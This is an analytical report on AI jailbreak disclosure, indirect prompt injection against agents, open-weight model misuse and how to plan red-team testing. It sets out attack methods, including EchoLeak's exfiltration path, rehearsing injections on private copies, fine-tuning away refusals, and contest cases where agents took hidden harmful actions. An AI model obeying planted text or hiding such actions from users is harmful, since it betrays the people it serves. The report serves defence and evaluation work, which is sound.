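Developers can score and fix only the jailbreaks they know about. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the programme unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected developers, and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay people for their reports, which makes it less attractive to someone who could sell a jailbreak to criminals.

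Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons does pay, but it is much more restrictive. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need permission to discuss a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. Anthropic sets payments with an internal rubric and decides what qualifies at its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's equivalent programme has similar terms, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

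A delay before publication gives the developer time to fix the problem, but permanent secrecy is harder to justify. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, and a researcher bound by one company's agreement may not be free to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once, and allow publication after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center.

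Google says it does not run such a programme because jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in under three weeks, which suggests that a developer can block a single technique quickly if it accepts more false refusals. Google's argument is stronger for models' underlying vulnerability to jailbreaks, which no developer has eliminated.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described its severity scale as an early draft and invited reports through HackerOne. By then, the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own grades, which share at least three of Anthropic's four criteria. The overlap brings the industry closer to a common scale, but the forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies being graded would still set the grading criteria.

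## Agents that read other people's text

An AI agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by searching an inbox, running code or filling in a form. To do this, it has to read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, any of which may contain a prompt injection. The attackers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were users, but in this kind of attack the user is the victim, and the attacker may control only one email.

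### Why models follow planted text

A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to obey only some of the parts, but training only makes the model more likely to do so and doesn't guarantee it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel said that no reliable mechanism enforces these boundaries.

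Databases had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately and by checking that each field has the expected format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that such checks don't work for prompt injection, because natural language has no fixed format.

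Ignoring every instruction in outside text wouldn't work either. A user who told her agent to deal with her inbox probably wants it to move a meeting when a colleague emails to ask. The agent has to judge which requests she would agree to, and an attacker can write a request that looks like one of them.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can open. The attacker in this threat model wants internal information but can't log in to the company's systems or query its Copilot. The employee only has to use Copilot occasionally for normal work.

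Reddy and Gujral describe the path from email to leak:

1. The attacker sends an email that reads like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and its search retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the planted instructions and adds an image link to its answer. The link's address contains sensitive details from the files.
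4. The employee's app loads the image automatically, and the request for it carries those details to the attacker.

Microsoft had three safeguards along this path: a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which the app could load content. The researchers got past all three. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

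Three safeguards in a row are much stronger than one only if the attacker can't practice beforehand. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of beating any one safeguard. An attacker who had to beat all three at once by luck would need about a million tries. An attacker with their own copy of the product, who can see which safeguard stopped them, can work on one at a time and keep each solution, which takes about 300 tries.

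Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's advisory called the flaw "AI command injection" and rated it critical. The researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a live product, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

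Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* describes EchoLeak as an extension of an earlier attack, already seen in a dozen products, that required the victim to click a link. A test of Copilot's model alone could have found that it followed planted instructions, but not that the app would then send the data out. Copilot's designers may not have thought of loading images, an ordinary feature, as a way to send data to outsiders.

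### A contest with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to deceive agents, for prizes totalling $40,000. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task and the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as a product review or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, a marketing email might get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

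About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools such as email or shopping systems (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that control a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). But this order doesn't hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when controlling a screen than when using tools, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of screen-control attempts. A company deploying a coding agent should look up the coding figure for its own model.

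Requiring the attack to stay hidden from the user lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action on about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the conditions for concealment in only about half of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of harmful actions met them. Concealment matters if the user could still undo the damage. If the agent has already sent a payment or published a password, telling the user afterward is too late, so the relevant rate is the higher one, which counts all harmful actions, concealed or not.

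The participants had more information than a real attacker usually would. They saw the conversation before the attack, knew which action the agent had to take, and could adapt their next attempt to its response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on how often a single exchange would fail. That claim is a little too strong, because a criminal with more to gain than a share of $40,000 might find better attacks. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier or harder to deceive than the products people use.

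### Rehearsing once for many victims

An attacker with content-only access usually gets one try at each victim and no feedback, but can first refine the text on their own copy of the product. The contest provides some evidence of how well an attack prepared this way would work.

Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model worked again on that same model at least half the time. An attacker who has found one working text may therefore have about an even chance with the next person who uses the same model, even if only one attempt in 200 succeeded during the search. The odds are probably lower in practice, because the re-runs kept the whole conversation identical, while a real victim's inbox, request and tools will be different.

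Rehearsing an attack on a different model works best if that model is hard to break. In the re-test, the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an easier open-weight model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant the victims use has the best chance by rehearsing on the most robust one available, so a company gains little by keeping its choice of model secret.

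An attacker can also reuse an attack with few changes. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The attacker can then put the text in front of many people at once. Suppose 100,000 people receive an email and 10% of them have an agent that reads it. The expected number of victims among those 10,000 agents depends on the chance that the text works on each:

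| Chance per agent | Where the figure comes from | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One known attack on Claude Fable 5.1, the best result in Anthropic's September tests | 10 |
| 0.5% | The contest's average for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 |
| 8.5% | The contest's average for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 850 |
| 50% | A text that has already worked on the same model | 5,000 |

The first three rates are averages over many different texts, but an email campaign normally uses one. Suppose that two out of every 1,000 candidate texts work half the time and the rest never work. The average rate is then 0.1%. An attacker who sends an untested text will almost certainly deceive nobody. An attacker who tests texts first will need about 1,000 tries to find one that works, and can then expect 5,000 victims. A low rate per attempt mostly measures how long this testing takes, and is a much weaker guide to how many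 people a finished attack would reach.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 makes the opposite point, that real attackers typically don't know the details of the target system and risk detection if they try repeatedly. Both are fair reasons to expect fewer successes than in a contest. The risk of detection is lower during rehearsals, which happen on the attacker's own account or, with an open-weight model, on their own computer. Someone is also more likely to notice an attack if the same email goes to 100,000 people, and the developer can then protect everyone at once, as Microsoft did with its server-side fix. An attacker with an effective text may therefore prefer to use it on a few valuable targets.

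### What the developers report

Anthropic has published more detail about prompt injection than its rivals. Its September 2026 card uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contests, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53% against most of the others. Fable 5.1 was weakest at screen control, where the rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

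These attacks are static. Gray Swan selected them because they worked on several models. Attacks tailored to a model make it look worse, so Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants hadn't attacked. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the score measures resistance to attacks that people designed for other models.

The attack success rate also depends on the collection of attacks. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. The benchmark reported in September had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which is the most likely reason for the increase.

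For coding agents, Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with and without *probes*, detectors that inspect outside text for injections before the model acts on it. These are the results with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
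|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The model that almost never failed at coding on the benchmark failed here in more than three-quarters of the scenarios. It also did worse than Opus 5, which it had beaten on the benchmark. Shade had more attempts and had practised on the same scenarios. But Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models and didn't retrain it for the new ones, so a version trained against Fable 5.1 would presumably do even better.

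The probes reduced the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by a factor of 4.5, but the number of scenarios broken fell only from 31 to 18. The share of successful attempts is more relevant for an attacker who sends one untested email, while the number of scenarios broken is more relevant for one who tests emails beforehand, because a single success is enough to find a text that works.

Screen control has been a weak point for some time. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

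The results for browsers look much better. The Decoder reported that Opus 5, in Anthropic's own software, resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, and suggested that the problem might be solved. Even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what browser agents encounter, zero failures in 129 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3%. According to the September card, its browser attacks came from testing the older Claude Opus 4.7, so they are static for newer models, yet they still succeed against those models when the additional safeguards are off. The safeguards therefore account for part of the resistance, and a new test would have to attack them too.

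OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave one number, which VentureBeat reports as a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on *connectors*, the links between a model and services such as email. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998. Read as failure rates, these scores are 3.7% and 0.2%, so the newer model failed about 18 times as often. A company would learn little from comparing this figure with Anthropic's, because the attacks, the surfaces and the number of attempts all differ.

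Google's models appear to have improved. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran the contest's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may be because contestants had designed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November system card, which again covers prompt injection. The earlier figures still show how much a result can change with the attacker, the surface and the number of tries.

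### What attackers have done so far

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two real campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. In one, they disguised the site as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending them cryptocurrency. In the other, they impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat their site as the genuine one.

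Zscaler then sent its own test agent to the sites, using 26 different models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. This is encouraging because a company can easily give its agent a list of the services it uses.

Four out of 26 is a share of models, not of agents in use. The campaign may have earned almost nothing if the four are rarely used for shopping or coding, or a good deal if one of them is popular. The attackers also risked little by targeting agents, because the fake documentation site tried to cheat human developers as well.

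These campaigns show that criminals now plant text for agents, but Mascellino's article doesn't identify anyone who lost money, and the payments it describes took place in a sandbox. A link in the article mentions ten injection texts that other researchers had found in the wild. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Counts of planted texts measure attempts rather than harm, and a successful injection may leave the victim with nothing to report.

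*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes demonstrations that July in which four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days. One team, from Manifold Security, showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's email, documents and calendar, because the agent didn't check whether a click had come from the user.

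This flaw was in the product around the model, so the product would have been vulnerable even if the model had resisted every planted text. The attacker needed an extension on the victim's computer, which is more than content-only access. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical for users who had let the agent act without asking. Such a flaw becomes more serious as the agent's permissions grow, regardless of how the model behaves.

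### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training, filters and probes all try to stop the agent from following planted text. The alternative is to accept that it will sometimes do so, and to arrange the system so that little harm follows. If N planted texts reach an agent, each succeeds with probability p, and a success costs h on average, the expected loss is

N × p × h.

A more resistant model lowers the chance that a planted text works, while tighter permissions lower the harm when one does. Suppose 1,000 planted texts reach a company's agents in a year, 1% of them work, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is $500,000. Making the model 100 times more resistant would reduce this to $5,000, and so would a limit of $500 on what an agent can spend or damage without approval.

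The spending limit doesn't depend on what attackers discover about the model, so it still limits losses when the model's resistance fails. If someone finds a text that works half the time and everyone copies it, the company with the resistant model expects to lose $25 million, while the one with the spending limit expects to lose $250,000.

Willison calls the most dangerous combination the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. EchoLeak had all three, and used automatic image loading to send the information out. Poireault reports a related guideline from Meta, the *rule of two*, which limits an agent to two of these properties in any session that doesn't require human approval.

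Fogel considers both ideas helpful for reducing harm but not complete defences, because attacks can work with only two of the properties. The trifecta is a good guide to theft, but it doesn't cover sabotage. In the contest's email scenario, for example, hiding a contract deadline from the user takes access to her inbox and a planted text, but no information has to leave the company.

Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent's decisions. One way is to divide the work between two models. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay invoices that arrive by email. The first model reads each email but has no tools, and may pass on only an amount, a date and an account number. Ordinary software checks that these have the right form and that the account belongs to a known supplier. The second model, which can make payments, never sees the email. A planted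 instruction can still make the first model report the wrong amount, but it can't make the second model forward the company's files.

### Testing the limits

Testers need skilled, adaptive attackers to measure how often the model fails to recognise planted text if the system's safety depends on it doing so. If safety depends on permissions instead, testers can assume that the attack has worked. They can then control the agent's tools themselves, try to do as much damage as possible, and record what the system allows, none of which requires clever wording. For Copilot, a tester could have skipped the planted email and checked directly whether anything in an answer could make the app contact an outside server.

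Such a test has to include routes that nobody meant to allow. Fogel described cases where a list of pre-approved commands made an attack easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on it. In other cases, the agent's output changed the limits of its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent. Testers should therefore try to combine permitted actions into a harmful one, and check whether the agent can change its sandbox's limits.

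Fixed rules need this kind of test, but a limit that relies on another model also needs to be tested with adaptive attacks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now uses both probes on incoming text and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. According to Anthropic, an attack has to defeat the two layers independently. Two layers are better than one, but both use judgement that an attacker can study. Johann Rehberger, for example, beat Claude Code's automatic safety check after testers had failed in all 720 runs.

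Asking the user to confirm each important action makes the user part of the system, so the test should include users. In the contest, the harmful actions resembled the agent's real task, such as an extra change to a program it was already repairing. A user who has approved 200 harmless changes may not examine the next one closely. Dziemian and colleagues also note that records of an agent's actions are usually too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A useful test would insert a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many users approve.

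### What the limits cost

Every limit removes something the agent could have done for an honest user. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations, and that Copilot may then ignore relevant information. For example, an employee who asks whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date needs the kind of email the restriction excludes.

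The rule of two has a similar effect on a personal assistant. Reading the inbox already involves private data and untrusted content, so the assistant must ask before it sends anything. Approving ten replies a day may be acceptable, but having to approve each one defeats the purpose for someone who wanted the agent to handle hundreds. The divided invoice system is easy to use for routine payments, but it can't act on a note saying the supplier has changed banks, which is a common request from real suppliers and also a common fraud.

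Filters can also prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks. One that Nasr and colleagues tested nearly halved the number completed. A developer should therefore measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks, whether it uses filters or permissions. With permissions, it can also choose which functions to limit. An agent that summarises public web pages and has no access to private data or payments needs few restrictions, because a successful injection would produce little more than a bad summary. An agent that can move money needs a limit on the amount, even if its model has the best score on every benchmark.

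## Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models

A company that runs an AI agent can filter what the agent reads, limit its permissions and switch it off. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls over every copy that other people run. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights the next month. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which is one of the few safeguards that can still help once anyone can download the model.

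### What the developer gives up

An attacker with the weights has white-box access, can make as many private queries as their hardware allows, and has no account to lose. The developer loses most of its defences:

- Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs, so an attacker running their own copy can leave them out.
- Rate limits and account bans have no effect, because the attacker doesn't use the developer's service.
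- Monitoring stops, because the developer never sees the requests.
- Patches reach only the people who install them, and an attacker can keep the old version.
- The developer can't withdraw the model. Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June, but Moonshot can't delete Kimi K3.1 Pro from other people's machines.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes this loss as permanent. It also lists benefits for users, who can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Fable 5's customers had no assurance that their model would stay available and unchanged.

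Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes even at four bits each, so most attackers would have to rent hardware. The rental firm could refuse a customer, but it doesn't normally read their prompts.

### Retraining instead of persuading

Refusal training stays in place when a model is published because it is part of the weights, but an attacker can undo it by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples. Companies use the same method to adapt models to their work.

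Let J be the cost of finding a jailbreak and R the cost of removing the refusals. The attacker can choose the cheaper route and pay

min(J, R).

If a jailbreak costs $100 and retraining the model to remove its refusals costs $500, better refusal training helps until a jailbreak costs $500 and makes no difference after that. The cost of retraining can also fall to almost nothing, because one person can do it and share the result, and everyone else then pays only for the download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

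A test that only sends inputs to the model measures J, so its results are weak evidence about misuse when R is lower. It is more useful to measure what the model can do once it no longer refuses.

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and five hours, 15 times as long, to develop one for a well-defended closed model. Under the assumptions used earlier for single timings, luck alone would produce a gap this large in about 6% of comparisons. The institute also found that some closed models took about as little time to jailbreak as the open one. But a developer can add safeguards to a weak closed model later, which isn't possible for copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

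### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release must cover how an attacker could feasibly modify the model.

Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. The attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. (Someone who could would have little use for gpt-oss.)

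The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", its threshold for significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm.

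In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall. In hacking, the extra training made no clear difference. The model still scored below o3 and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals did not help because the model had never refused the hacking tasks before the extra training. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly.

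OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High", and the company released gpt-oss.

This test fits the access level because it gave the attacker the weights and a large budget, then measured what the model could do. Its main weakness is that attackers' methods will improve after the release, while OpenAI can't change the weights attackers already have. The result is therefore good evidence about a wealthy attacker in 2025, but weaker evidence about one in 2027. Wallace and colleagues also used fairly simple software around the model and didn't try adding back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

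Wallace and colleagues also found that, on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They didn't fine-tune those other models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. But a developer who looks only at the difference from existing models can justify a long series of releases that each add a little capability. If ten releases each score two points more than the last, open models gain 20 points without any single release looking dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

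### What Moonshot's scores show

Moonshot tested how often models could exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores in the first two columns. The third column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
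| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |

Removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. But Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it met that aim on this test, since DeepSeek's model scored higher.

The effect of the cuts may even be luck. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it had 21, the model's score was two tasks lower with the cuts. Two equally good models, each with an 86% chance of succeeding at every task, would differ by two or more tasks about half the time. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large for luck to explain.

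An attacker can also retry. If the released model had the same 81% chance on every task, a second try would raise its success rate to 96%, above the uncut model's rate on a single try. The real gain would be smaller, because the model would probably fail some tasks on every try.

The scores also don't measure how much of the lost skill an attacker could restore by fine-tuning. Much hacking material is public, so attackers can still get it despite Moonshot's cuts. Evidence from biology suggests that the effect of such cuts varies. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biological sources when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological skills. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

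Moonshot could measure this by fine-tuning the released model on public hacking material with budgets of, say, $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and recording the score at each budget. If $1,000 restored the lost points, the cuts would stop hardly anyone. If it took $1 million, they would stop most criminals until someone spent the money and shared the fine-tuned model.

### The first outside test

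In December, the UK institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June only to trusted partners. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model broke into the hardest network.

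Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. But the test does show that a model anyone can download can sometimes carry out such an attack from start to finish.

Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, and the institute didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. J was zero for these tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If failed runs cost the same and three in ten runs succeed, an attacker would pay about $140 per success.

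The tests compared the models' abilities. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi as released, so an ordinary attacker could get the tested version of Kimi but not the tested version of Mythos 5. The small corporate network had antivirus software and other basic protections, but nobody was defending any of the networks. The institute cautions that the results don't necessarily show that either model could compromise a well-defended network.

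The institute didn't test the version trained without Moonshot's cuts, so its results can't show whether the cuts helped. They do support Moonshot's finding that the new model is much better at hacking than Kimi K3. The institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July on 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

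AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This lag limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 in June, and by November anyone could download a model that did as well on these networks. The restriction still gave defenders about five months to prepare.

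### Serving an open-weight model behind filters

A company can also download an open-weight model and serve it to other people. For example, a travel agency could use Kimi K3.1 Pro to read customers' emails and change their bookings. Customers can use this copy only through the agency, so the agency can filter inputs and outputs, limit queries, suspend accounts and monitor use. It can also fix a weakness or replace the model. But the agency has to set up these protections itself. The UK institute used Kimi through an API, and the model still refused nothing.

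The agency can't make the model secret again, so an attacker can download the same weights and practise unobserved. The downloaded copy is an ideal substitute for developing a transfer attack, but the attacker doesn't have the agency's filters, its instructions to the model or any fine-tuning it has done. The threat model should therefore combine white-box access to the original model with black-box or content-only access to the agency's service. Testers can develop attacks on a private copy and then try them on the whole service, much as researchers did with Magika and Gmail.

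To measure a filter's effect, testers should run the same attacks with and without it and change nothing else. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with the same model on another host, which had none. But reasoning mode was also on in the first case and off in the second, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

The filters do little to prevent serious misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can run their own copy of the model or find a more permissive host. They mainly protect the agency, for example from a customer who tries to talk the assistant into an undeserved refund.

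Resistance to prompt injection still matters here because the attacker wants something that doesn't come with the weights, such as a traveller's card details or control of a booking. Retraining a private copy of the model won't provide these, so the attacker has to manipulate the copy that the agency runs. Input tests are informative here because neither the agency nor its honest customers have any reason to remove whatever resistance the developer trained into that copy. Filters on incoming email can also help.

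The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt injections were succeeding less often over time, but that skilled attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of succeeding. An attacker who has the model's weights can make most of them on a private copy.

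An agency that fine-tunes the model should repeat the injection tests on the final version, because the developer's results apply only to the published weights.

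## Deciding how much testing a deployment justifies

A company that runs a model behind its own filters could spend an afternoon or a year testing its own service with attacks. Given enough time, someone will probably find an attack that works, so the company can't plan to test until every attack fails. It has to decide which attacks would do enough harm to be worth looking for, how hard to look, and when the money would do more good elsewhere.

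### A procedure in seven steps

1. List what a manipulated output can cause. A false sentence about a refund is harmless if nobody acts on it, but costs money if software pays out because of it.
2. Name the attackers and estimate what success is worth to each. A prankster and a thief want different outputs, so a test against one is weak evidence about the other.
3. Fix each attacker's access and knowledge: what they can send, what they see in return, how many tries they get, and whether they can rehearse on a copy.
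4. Ask what cheaper routes they have. Someone who can get the same result without touching the model will usually do so, as with knocking over a stop sign.
5. Choose the strength of attack. A static list represents people who copy something from a forum. If success is worth more than a few days' wages, the test needs skilled people who adapt.
6. Set a stopping rule before the test starts. Testers who choose one afterwards can stop whenever the results look good.
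7. Write down which changes will reopen the test.

A team that starts at step 5 by downloading a benchmark accepts someone else's answers to the first four steps. A team that works through those steps may find that it can stop early, because more work on the model has little value if the worst output would cost less than the test, or if attackers have an easier route that the company can't close.

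### How much knowledge to assume

Testers should usually know more about the system than a real attacker is likely to, because a test employs a few people for a few weeks, while attackers can keep probing for as long as the product is available. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), compensates for this by giving the testing team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser blocking thresholds.

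A sensible default is to show testers the whole design, including the model's instructions and the filter's rules, but to give them only the accounts and permissions that a real attacker could get. The design may leak, which is the assumption behind Kerckhoffs's principle. But each attacker has to obtain their own account or order number, and the company can cancel it.

The drawback of this default is that informed testers will succeed sooner than most customers would. A company that assumes customers would be just as fast may add filters that annoy honest users for little benefit. If the company needs to know how long an ordinary attacker would take, it can run a smaller test in which testers have only a customer's knowledge and access.

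Evaluators' extra knowledge can't always make up for an attacker's greater skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state's specialists, whose abilities are classified. A company that expects such attackers can't rely on a test that found no successful attacks, and should limit what a manipulated model could access.

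### A shop assistant without tools

An online furniture shop might have a chatbot that answers questions about its products. The bot reads the shop's own product pages and whatever the customer types. It can't access orders or change prices.

An attacker might make a shop's chatbot write something offensive, do their homework, give dangerous information or promise a discount that doesn't exist. Most of these goals are easier to achieve without attacking the chatbot. A prankster can fake an embarrassing screenshot within a minute by editing the page in a browser, and anyone who wants free homework help can open a free chatbot. Someone looking for dangerous information can usually get the same model elsewhere, so the shop's copy adds little risk unless it lacks safeguards that other services have. The shop can check this by sending the same harmful requests to its own chatbot and to the model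 developer's service.

The remaining risk is that a customer tricks the bot into promising a false discount. The checkout calculates the price, so the promise doesn't lower it automatically, but the customer may demand that the shop honor the promise. If 500 people a year try this, 10% succeed, and each dispute costs the shop $40, the shop loses $2,000 a year.

An outside firm offers a thorough adaptive test for $25,000. Even if all 500 attempts succeeded, the shop would lose only $20,000 a year, so the test couldn't pay for itself within that year. The shop can therefore turn the offer down without knowing the success rate.

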